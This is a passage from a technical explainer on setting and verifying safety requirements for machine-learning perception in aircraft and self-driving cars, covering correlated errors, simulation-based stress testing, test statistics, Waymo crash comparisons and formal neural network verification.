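| Concentrated in the 1% of approaches with glare | 0.1 | 0.0098 | 49 times |
| In all twelve images or in none | 0.1 | 0.1 | 500 times |

In glare, about 98% of approaches have seven or more misses among the twelve images and so end without a confirmation. Approaches in glare contribute 0.0098 to the total, and all the others contribute 0.00003. The last row is the extreme case, in which the extra eleven images add no information.

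All three rows have the same average miss probability, so all three detectors could pass a test on individual images. With the average still at 0.1, the glare case would meet the budget only if glare affected no more than about one approach in 6,500. How often glare occurs depends on airports, sun angles and camera mounts, so a developer cannot meet that limit by improving the network.

### What Pai's reply covers

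Pai concedes that the results are not independent, because the images form a correlated series and a network that always gives the same answer to the same image will pass that correlation on to its results. He replies that he uses the binomial model to specify requirements, not to verify them. He argues that the requirements meet the safety objective by construction, and that testers must then check the component against them with correlated data.

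He supports this by comparing random misses with the best case, in which the network is right on every image, and the worst case, in which it is consistently wrong. Random misses lie between the two, so he concludes that requirements derived from them are the minimum needed, and that any component verified to meet those requirements will also meet the safety objective.

This works for one of his requirements, the first on his list, under which the whole component must fail to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. A team that tests this directly, on complete approaches in realistic proportions, will discover the glare problem whatever formula it used earlier. But each approach then counts as a single trial, and the team needs a great many trials to show such a low failure rate.

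The reply does not justify the 0.1 figure. Clustered misses lie between random and hopeless behaviour, just as random misses lie between perfect and hopeless behaviour. The detector in the glare example has clustered misses, yet its average miss probability is exactly 0.1. The "by construction" claim therefore holds only if misses are independent. A detector also does not strictly need to meet the figure. One that saw the sign in every second image would have a miss probability of 0.5 and would still deliver six detections out of twelve every time. A team can use 0.1 as a design target to judge early whether a network is worth pursuing, but meeting it is weak evidence that crews will get their alerts.

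*The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception in automated driving, addresses the same difficulty more generally. Dangerous behaviour usually comes from a sequence of errors, but the perception component processes single frames. If it misplaces an oncoming car in several consecutive frames, the vehicle can misjudge the car's speed and make a hazardous left turn. *The missing link* proposes a "linking expression" that bounds the probability of such a sequence in terms of the probabilities of single-frame errors. The expression can differ between conditions. Pai's binomial formula is one such expression and might serve for clear mornings. When the sun is in the lens, a safer expression would assume that one missed image means a missed sign.

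### A longer chain, in a car

The survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, finds that little work has tried to derive requirements for learned components systematically and trace them back to the system. Most of the methods it reviews do not explain the reasoning that connects the two levels. For example, one uses six modelling techniques and a matrix of related elements without saying why the elements are related. Even AMLAS and SACE, the York methods, require a team to derive such requirements but give little detail on how. Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend "satisfaction arguments", written explanations of why meeting the lower-level requirement is enough to meet the higher-level one.

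Nobody can fully define many of the things a network is supposed to recognise, such as a pedestrian, so human labels vary. The survey cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and matched their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. An error rate measured against labels like these is uncertain, however many images the sample contains.

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) attempt the full derivation, from tolerable accident rate to model requirement, for a car that keeps itself centred in its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second (about 70 miles per hour). A network finds the lane markings in each camera image, a tracker uses them to estimate the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers.

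| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Whole car | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Sideways position wrong by more than 0.66 metres for no more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour; no guessing from old markings for longer than 0.94 seconds |
| Lane-detection component | Fewer than 94 frames in a row without a detected marking |
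| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, mean squared position error below 0.66 metres |

Accuracy here is the share of all answers that are right, and precision is the share of reported markings that are real. The upper levels make sense. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 0.95 metres to spare on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres is tolerable for a moment but dangerous if it lasts, and the requirements therefore limit runs of errors. Their template also has a field for the number of inputs over which a requirement applies, which Pai's per-image figure doesn't specify.

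The derivation of the model's requirement is less convincing. Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that errors persist because successive images resemble each other. They model this with a growth factor of 1.05 and require the probability of failure over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They calculate that the model may therefore be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then settle on 0.889, explaining that they balanced the calculated figure against safeguards elsewhere in the car and offline validation results. The lower figure permits about four times as many errors. They do not calculate how many of the extra errors the safeguards can compensate for, so the final requirement cannot be traced numerically to the hazard.

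The accuracy requirement adds little, because any model that meets the recall and precision requirements is right more than 90% of the time anyway. The limit on frames without a detection is more worrying. It allows up to 79.8% of frames to contain none, and if frames were independent, the probability of 94 such frames in a row would be 0.798⁹⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The limit therefore apparently relies on the independence assumption that the growth factor was meant to replace. On a real road, a stretch of worn-away paint that takes a second to pass would produce the whole run. The position requirement also contains a mistake. Squared error is measured in square metres, so a mean of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which is more than the perception requirement allows.

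Shahbeigi and colleagues defer the full derivations to later work, which may close some of these gaps. They also add a rule, absent from Pai, that the team must go back through the safety process if validation finds any reproducible failure. Their reason is that failures reliably triggered by certain inputs will continue until somebody removes the cause, so a low probability does not make them acceptable. The rule is impossible to satisfy literally, because a fixed network reproduces every one of its mistakes, but it is sound when applied to patterns of failure. For example, if a detector fails whenever the sun is low, the team should fix that defect and not count it toward the 10% allowance.

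### Why average accuracy is a poor requirement

Accuracy counts images that have no bearing on the hazard. If 1% of the images from a taxiing aircraft contain a no-entry sign, a detector that never reports one is 99% accurate but useless. Pai avoids this by counting only images that contain a sign, which measures recall. But recall is also an average. In the glare example, suppose the developers improve the network until it misses no signs outside glare. Its recall rises from 90% to 99.2%, but the component still fails 49 times as often as its budget allows.

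Shahbeigi and Hawkins likewise warn that recall, whether high or low, does not translate directly into safe or unsafe operation. Besides hiding clusters, an average counts all misses equally, although missing a pedestrian on the pavement may have no consequences and missing one in the car's path may be fatal. A detector could therefore improve its score by getting better only at the harmless cases.

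A better requirement states the conditions in which it applies. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) proposes writing each performance requirement together with the part of the operational design domain in which it must hold, and Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the lane-centring domain in the same way. For the sign detector, the team would set a separate limit for each condition, such as low sun or rain at night. Good results on a large number of easy images could then no longer offset failures in glare. Within each condition, the team would still have to test whole approaches to a sign, because splitting the data by condition does not make successive frames independent.

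Requirements of this kind expose how little data there may be for the conditions that matter. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained an object detector on a large set of driving images and measured how often it found people. Recall was about 65% over all 24,650 people in the validation images, almost the same in clear daylight, and about 58% on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found 5 people out of 22, and Herd and colleagues put the expected recall there at 25% after allowing for the small sample. People in the same foggy image are not independent trials, so even 22 may overstate the evidence. The pooled estimate looks very precise because it combines all the counts, which hides the uncertainty about rare conditions such as fog. For the foggy case, Herd and colleagues suggest restricting the detector's use or collecting more data before anyone relies on it.

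## Testing the component and the system as black boxes

Recorded data contain few examples of rare conditions such as fog at dawn, so test teams create those conditions in a simulator and look for combinations that make the system fail. They can also simulate situations that would be too dangerous to test on a real taxiway.

### The set-up

In Corso and colleagues' scheme, a simulator runs the system in its environment while the tester applies disturbances. For the aircraft braking system, these could be fog density, the sun's position, a slight camera shift and taxiing speed, each of which can change during the approach. The tester also needs a failure condition precise enough for a computer to check. In one of the survey's examples, an aircraft collision avoidance system fails if two aircraft are ever less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same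 moment. For the braking system, a run could count as a failure if the crew has no alert when the aircraft is 66 metres from the sign, because the pilot needs that distance to react and brake.

Engineers can test the sign detector alone in the same way, by feeding it image sequences and checking whether it confirms the sign. This takes less work than simulating the whole aircraft, but only a test of the whole system can show whether an alert came too late.

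Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Two of them require a probability model, which is an estimate of how often each disturbance occurs in service.

| Task | Result | Needs a probability model? |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | One sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail | No |
| Most-likely failure analysis | The failing sequence with the highest probability | Yes |
| Failure probability estimation | The total probability of all failing sequences | Yes |

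### Finding any failure

A tester could try random disturbances until something fails, but this takes too long if failures are rare. An optimisation method searches faster if each run returns a graded score. "Alert" or "no alert" is a poor score because nearly all runs get the same result. A better score is the margin between the distance at which the alert sounds and the minimum distance required. If the minimum is 66 metres, an alert at 70 metres has a margin of 4 metres and one at 67 metres has a margin of 1 metre. A negative margin is a failure.

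Simulated annealing, one of the optimisation methods in the survey, would search for a negative margin like this:

1. Choose any sequence of disturbances, run the simulator and record the margin.
2. Change the sequence slightly at random and run it again.
3. If the new run fails, stop and report it.
4. If the margin has shrunk, continue from the new sequence. If it has grown by d metres, continue from the new sequence with probability exp(−βd), and otherwise go back to the old one.
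5. Repeat from step 2.

With β set to 1, the search has a 37% chance of accepting a sequence that is one metre safer than the current one, and a 5% chance of accepting one that is three metres safer. Accepting safer sequences helps it escape dead ends, where every small change makes the approach safer even though a failure exists elsewhere.

The method only needs a simulator that accepts a sequence and returns a score. Its weakness is that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Ten possible disturbances at each of twelve images give 10¹² sequences.

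A search may find a failure in fog thicker than any airport has ever recorded. Before spending months on a repair, developers will want to know whether the failure could plausibly happen.

### Finding the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable path to a failure. At each step of a simulated run, the method adds the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it applies to the run's score. A run that ends without a failure receives a large penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest score is the most probable failing run.

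Suppose two six-step runs both end without an alert. In the first, the disturbances have a probability of 0.01 at three steps and 0.9 at the other three. In the second, the probability is 0.3 at all six steps. The first run scores −14.1 and the second −7.2, so the second is 1,000 times more likely. A failure caused by several mildly unfavourable conditions can therefore deserve attention before one that requires three very unlikely disturbances.

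To find high-scoring runs, testers often use a planning method called Monte Carlo tree search. It stores the sequences of disturbances it has tried as a tree. In each round it follows a promising branch to its end, adds a new disturbance, and simulates the rest of the run using a simple rule to choose further disturbances. It then uses the run's score to update its estimate of every earlier choice on that branch, so later rounds more often try choices that led towards likely failures. Other testers train a second learned system to choose the disturbances. This handles long runs better, but the system can be difficult to train and need many simulations.

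None of these searches is guaranteed to find the most likely failure. Their ranking of failures also depends on the probability model. If the model assigns too small a probability to low sun, the search will rank glare failures too low.

### Estimating the probability of failure

The direct way to estimate a failure probability is to draw disturbances as often as they occur in service and count the failures. For rare failures, nearly all of those runs succeed and add little information. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test than in service, and then reduces the weight of the failures they produce. If p(x) is the probability of a disturbance in service and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimate from N runs is

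P(failure) ≈ (1/N) · Σ p(x) / q(x), summed over the runs that fail.

In the invented glare example from the previous section, glare affects 1% of approaches, and 98% of those end without a confirmed sign. In 1,000 ordinary runs, a tester would expect about ten failures, too few for a precise estimate. Suppose the tester instead simulates glare in half of the runs. About 490 of the 500 glare runs then fail, and each counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. The weighted total is 9.8, and dividing it by 1,000 gives the correct probability of 0.0098. Leaving aside the rare failures outside glare, the typical error falls from about 32% of the estimate to about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need nearly 100 times as many runs to match that precision.

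This worked because the tester already knew that glare was the problem. With the cross-entropy method, the tester tries to identify such problems from the runs themselves. The tester starts with test conditions close to those in service, runs a batch, and keeps the most dangerous runs, often 1% to 20% of the batch, even if none of them failed. The tester then shifts the test conditions towards those of the runs kept and runs another batch. After several rounds, failures are common enough to count and weight.

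Importance sampling gives unreliable estimates when the test conditions omit a cause of failure or include it too rarely. If wet markings also hide the sign but the tester never simulates rain, the estimate will miss those failures however many runs it uses. If the tester simulates rain in very few runs, a single failure in rain can carry a huge weight and make the estimate erratic. Corso and colleagues treat large weights as a warning that the test conditions were badly chosen.

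### Bayesian safety validation

Realistic simulators can be slow, so a method that needs fewer runs is valuable. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a Gaussian process, a fast statistical model, to the results so far. The model predicts whether the system will fail in untested conditions and gives the uncertainty of each prediction.

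In each round, the team runs three new conditions in the real simulator: one where the model is least certain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one that is predicted to fail and is likely to occur in service. The team then adds the three results to the data, refits the model and repeats the process.

Moss and colleagues applied this method to a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft. They varied the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway, generated images in the flight simulator X-Plane, and counted a missed runway as a failure. After 333 rounds and 999 images, they had found 571 failures, where random sampling would have found about six. They estimated the failure probability at 5.8 × 10⁻³, and the estimate had settled after just over 400 images. Because the method is designed to find failures, the 57% failure rate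 among the tested images overstates how often the detector misses runways.

The final estimate comes from the statistical model rather than the detector. For problems with two variables, Moss and colleagues evaluate the model at 250,000 points and add up the probability of those where it predicts failure. This is accurate only if the model has found the real boundaries. On three artificial problems with known answers, the estimate was within 1% of the true probability. With uniformly random points in place of the chosen ones, the errors were between 5% and 26%. The true probability is unknown for the runway detector, so they could not check that estimate this way.

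The runway result also covers a narrow set of conditions. Moss and colleagues name weather, time of day, roll angle and different airports as possible extensions, but each extra variable enlarges the space to search, and a Gaussian process becomes slow with many data points.

They also warn that the figure depends heavily on the assumed operating conditions. Their model gives the approach angle a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. A detector that fails at every angle above 4.5 degrees would fail on 0.13% of approaches under that model, but on 2.3% if the true standard deviation were 0.75. This modest error in modelling how pilots fly would make the estimate 17 times too low.

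### When a search finds nothing

A thousand runs without a failure support a statement about the failure probability if they were drawn at random from service conditions. Runs chosen by a search do not directly support such a statement, because the search does not draw them in the proportions that occur in service. When a search finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was.

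A search for failures can concentrate on one region and overlook another. Moss and colleagues tested parts of their method on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions, using 90 runs each time. The estimated failure probability was wrong by about 4% when they used all three ways of choosing points, and by 94% when they used only the rule that follows predicted boundaries.

Testers measure coverage, meaning how thoroughly the runs fill the space of possible conditions. One measure lays a grid over the space and averages the distance from each grid point to the nearest run. High coverage makes it less likely that a large failure region remains undetected, but small ones can still be missed. If a failure region fills a thousandth of the space, 1,000 uniformly random runs will miss it 37% of the time. These measures also rely on the distance between conditions, but a network may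 give different answers to two nearly identical images.

A team can test its search for defects by planting a known one, for instance by making a copy of the detector ignore signs at certain sun angles. If the search misses the planted defect, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that the detector has none.

### The arithmetic of failure-free tests

When testers draw independent operations at random from service conditions, they can turn a perfect record into a limit on the failure probability. If the true probability is p, the chance of n operations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show at 95% confidence that p lies below some limit, the tester needs enough operations for a system exactly at that limit to have had at most a 5% chance of passing:

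n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) used this formula in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, to ask whether developers could prove self-driving cars safe by driving them. The table shows their result for road deaths alongside Pai's limit for the sign detector and the aviation baseline of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

| Limit to demonstrate | Failure-free testing at 95% confidence | How long that would take |
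|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation | About 15,000 operations | Two years at 20 approaches a day |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | About 3 billion hours | About 340 years for 1,000 aircraft that never land |

The formula requires far fewer failure-free operations than Hoeffding's inequality, which Corso and colleagues suggest for the same purpose. Hoeffding's inequality would require 46 million for the sign detector, because its bound does not tighten when the failure rate is close to zero.

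A test of 15,000 approaches is feasible, but the detector has to be much better than its limit to be likely to pass without a failure. A detector with a true failure probability of 10⁻⁴, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance. For a 90% chance, it would have to be about 28 times better than required. A team that expects an occasional failure can plan a longer test, with about 23,700 approaches if it allows one failure and about 31,500 if it allows two. It must choose the number of failures it will allow in advance. If the developers repair the detector after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier successes were from a different detector.

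Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that testing could not feasibly establish failure rates as low as the one in the 10⁻⁹ row for life-critical software. Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion for road deaths. They added that the 275 million miles assume no deaths. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles and be involved in some 96 deaths, which would take their 100 cars about 400 years. A safer fleet would need even longer to reach the same precision, because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury could show that the injury rate is acceptable.

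### What the simulator gets wrong

Teams use simulation because they cannot drive that many miles, but a simulated mile counts as evidence only if the system would have behaved the same way on a real road. Simulated fog may scatter light differently from real fog, or a simulated aircraft may brake too well. Such errors can make the system look better or worse than it is. An automated search for failures can also find a display fault that makes a sign flicker and report it as a failure of the detector.

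A simple inequality shows how simulator error enters the result:

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure where the simulator predicts success).

Simulation can estimate the first term on the right as precisely as computing resources allow, but only real tests can measure the other term. Suppose a team drives 300 real approaches, recreates each one in the simulator, and never sees a real failure where the simulator predicted success. By the same arithmetic as before, it can claim at 95% confidence that such disagreements occur on less than about 1% of approaches. That bound is 50 times the sign detector's whole budget. To bring it below 2 × 10⁻⁴, the team would need about 15,000 matched approaches, which is the amount of real testing it hoped to avoid by using simulation.

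A team can do better only if it has other grounds for trusting the simulator, such as laboratory measurements of how fog and glare affect the camera. Moss and colleagues call matching the simulator to reality an important research challenge. They suggest flying representative cases that are safe to fly and comparing the detector's outputs in flight and in simulation. This would expose large discrepancies, but a few dozen flights could not confirm a failure probability of one in several thousand.

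Simulation is easier to trust when it finds failures, because engineers can recreate a suspected failure on a closed taxiway and see whether it is real. After that check, it no longer matters how the simulator found the failure.

### Driverless miles on real roads

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

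| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. So few crashes leave some uncertainty, but even at the top of the 95% confidence interval, just under nine crashes, the rate would be about 85% below the human rate.

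The human figures are estimates too. Many drivers never report their crashes, so Waymo corrects its injury benchmark by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier, peer-reviewed comparison based on 56.7 million miles.

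The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, made its own comparison with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. The results for police-reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% more in Austin. IIHS used Waymo's mileage, so its study is an independent check on the crash analysis but not on the distance driven.

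Together, these comparisons are good evidence that Waymo's service has had fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on city streets in those places. They don't show a lower death rate. The total of 271.3 million miles is close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only if no one dies over that distance. Waymo does not publish deaths separately, and says its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant comparison.

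The comparison leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and includes almost no driving in snow. Its results don't transfer to other companies. IIHS counted ten police-reportable crashes involving vehicles from Zoox, another robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate because Zoox does not publish its mileage.

An average over all crashes also hides differences between types of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. The record covers the whole service, including the staff who assist the cars remotely, so a regulator cannot infer from it how often the camera network misses a pedestrian. The other sensors may have caught most of those errors.

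### After an update or in a new city

An old test result can become misleading when a software update changes which inputs the model gets wrong, or when deployment in a new city changes how often each input occurs.

Retraining may improve a detector in fog and make it worse in glare. Waymo's figures combine all its software releases, because dividing the miles between them would leave too few for each. The combined figures can be used to judge how the service has affected road safety so far, but a new release could be worse than average without visibly changing the total. Waymo bases its release decisions on evaluating each release under its safety framework and safety case, and uses the crash data only afterwards, to check whether that process worked.

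Corso and colleagues describe a method that uses earlier, weaker versions of a learned system to find the conditions in which the final version is likely to fail, since the versions tend to fail in related ways. It is therefore sensible to test a new release first in the conditions where the previous one failed. Passing that test shows that the developers repaired known problems, but not how often new ones will occur.

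Replaying recordings helps more. A team that has kept 15,000 recorded approaches can run a new sign detector on all of them in a few hours, as long as the developers have not trained it on those recordings or used them to choose between versions. Replay works here because the detector does not affect what the camera records before the alert. But a new version of a self-driving car may brake or steer differently, and once it does, the recording no longer shows what its cameras would have seen.

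To estimate performance in a new city, a team can reweight old results by how often each condition occurs there. If glare affects 3% of approaches at a new airport instead of 1%, the detector in the glare example will miss about 2.9% of signs instead of 1%. This calculation assumes that glare is equally harmful at both airports, and it cannot cover conditions absent from the old data. Waymo's current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so reweighting its record cannot predict how its cars would perform in a snowy city.

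Waymo's results in Atlanta show how quickly a new city can provide evidence. After 5.4 million miles there, Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, a statistically significant difference. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. By June 2026, after 8.6 million miles, Waymo listed its rate of these serious crashes as 100% lower than the benchmark, meaning it had none. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as they are would have a 15% chance of having none.

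### Starting from earlier evidence

The failure-free formula treats each system as if nobody knew anything about it before the test. Developers may reasonably object that they have followed a careful process, or that the previous release had a good record. Bayesian methods let them count such evidence by starting from a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate was before testing. A prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely barely reduces the number of test operations, and the sign detector would still need about 15,000. A more optimistic prior reduces the number further, but a developer could choose one that gives the desired answer.

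Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from reliability research, limits that freedom. The developers don't have to specify a complete prior. They justify one limited claim, such as being 90% confident that the detector's failure probability is at most 2 × 10⁻⁵, ten times better than required. The analyst then assumes the worst prior consistent with that claim. It puts the 90% exactly at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the remaining 10% just above the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴, where an inadequate detector is hardest to distinguish from an adequate one. After n failure-free operations, the confidence that the detector meets its limit is at least

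θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ],

where θ is the prior confidence, ε is the better rate and L is the limit.

| Prior confidence in a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ or lower | Failure-free operations for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16,400 |
| 75% | 10,300 |
| 90% | 4,150 |
| 95% | 0 |

A team that starts with 90% confidence needs less than a third of the usual number of tests, while one that starts at 50% gets no reduction. In the last row, the prior confidence already equals the confidence required, so the method calls for no tests. This is dangerous because the conclusion then depends entirely on whether the prior was justified.

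The record of a previous release can support a prior, but the team has to lower its confidence because the update may have made things worse. A proof that covers part of the operational design domain could also support a prior. Even a strong prior does little to help a team show that it meets the strictest limits. A team that starts with 90% confidence in a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour would still need about 830 million failure-free hours to show a rate below 10⁻⁹.

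## Verifying the network from the inside

However many approaches a team simulates, it tries only some of the inputs that the sign detector could receive. White-box verification covers a whole set of inputs at once. An engineer chooses the set X and a property that the output must have, then runs a tool that tries to prove from the network's weights that

for every x in X, the output f(x) has the property,

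where f is the function that the network computes. The tool may find a proof, or it may find a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lacks the property. It may also run out of time, which leaves the question open.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its two hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common kind, which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. The output y is their sum:

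h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. h₂ has the same range, so y lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method fails to prove the property.

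The property still holds. For y to reach 2, both hidden units would have to equal 1 at once, but they can't both be positive, because h₁ is positive only when x₁ is the larger input and h₂ only when x₂ is. The interval method doesn't account for this because it treats the two units separately.

Splitting the problem into two cases proves the property. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the same argument applies with the units swapped. The two cases cover every possible input, so y never exceeds 1.

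Linear bounds give the same answer here without a split. Let z = x₁ − x₂. Between z = −1 and z = 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the line joining its endpoints, so h₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2. By the same reasoning, h₂ ≤ (1 − z)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels z and gives y ≤ 1.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Verification tools calculate linear bounds of this kind for every layer of a deep network. Each bound is slightly loose. In the example, when the two inputs are equal, the line allows h₁ to be as high as 0.5, although its true value is 0. Over many layers, such gaps can grow until the final bound is useless. The leading tools therefore combine bounds with splitting, in a procedure called branch and bound:

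1. Calculate bounds on the output for the whole set. If they guarantee the property, the proof is finished.
2. Otherwise search the set for a counterexample. If one turns up, the property is false.
3. If neither step settles the matter, split the set in two. The tool can halve the range of one input, or separate the inputs that switch a particular ReLU on from those that leave it at 0.
4. Repeat the procedure for each part. The property holds if it holds in every part.

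Once a split has fixed whether a ReLU is on or off, the unit is linear and needs no approximation. When every ReLU is fixed, the remaining problem is linear, and a computer can solve it exactly. The procedure therefore always reaches an answer for a ReLU network if it has enough time. But each split can double the number of parts, so a network with 300 ReLUs could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ parts, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

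Nobody expects to find a method that is fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. This means, first, that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, by running the network once. It also means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. One of those is 3-SAT, the puzzle of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. A clause might be "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

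1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it does not. A network can contain one such unit for each clause, and a few more ReLUs to reject inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Asking whether its output can reach a certain value is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for all networks would solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible.

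NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many individual problems are much easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved every problem in a set of 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables.

### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

With Reluplex, published in 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues made the case that verification could handle networks built for practical use. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It first ignores the rule that links each ReLU's input to its output, then repairs violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues also proved in the same paper that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete.

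Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had trained 45 small networks to replace a very large lookup table. Each network has five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, 300 ReLUs in six layers, and five outputs, each the score for one possible piece of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One requirement is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

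Engineers could write this property down because every input is a physical quantity, such as distance or speed. The input set consists of a range for each quantity and can cover a large share of the situations an aircraft might meet.

The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. At the 2026 competition, the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property. Three tools settled all 186, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed only about two seconds for many of them. Part of the speedup comes from faster hardware, since α,β-CROWN runs on a graphics processor.

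Experts had written these properties for networks intended for aircraft, and 47 of the 186 checks produced a counterexample. Each counterexample gives engineers a specific input to examine, which they might not have found by testing. It does not show that the aircraft would collide, because the advice might still be adequate or the situation might never arise in flight.

### Network sizes and solve rates

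The competition, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the verifier α,β-CROWN won that year. It solved 2,575 cases in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. In 2026 it won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 cases (94%). The networks in both years ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The main track grew from 16 sets of problems to 24, so the rise in solved cases does not measure progress.

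The 94% also depends on which problems people submitted. Almost a third of the 2026 cases came from one set of very small text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those cases. Without them, it solved 91%. The table gives its 2026 results for six other sets.

| Networks | Weights | Inputs that vary | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
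| Taxiing controller with generated images | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photograph classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photograph classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that some properties can now be proved for networks with millions of weights, so the 2020 view of Corso and colleagues that engineers must generally test such networks as black boxes is now too strong. The properties proved for VGGNet-16 are modest, though, and some allow only a single pixel to change. Size alone also does not decide whether a proof is possible. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 weights, but the tool left 77 of their 200 cases unsolved, partly because transformers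 contain more complicated operations than ReLUs.

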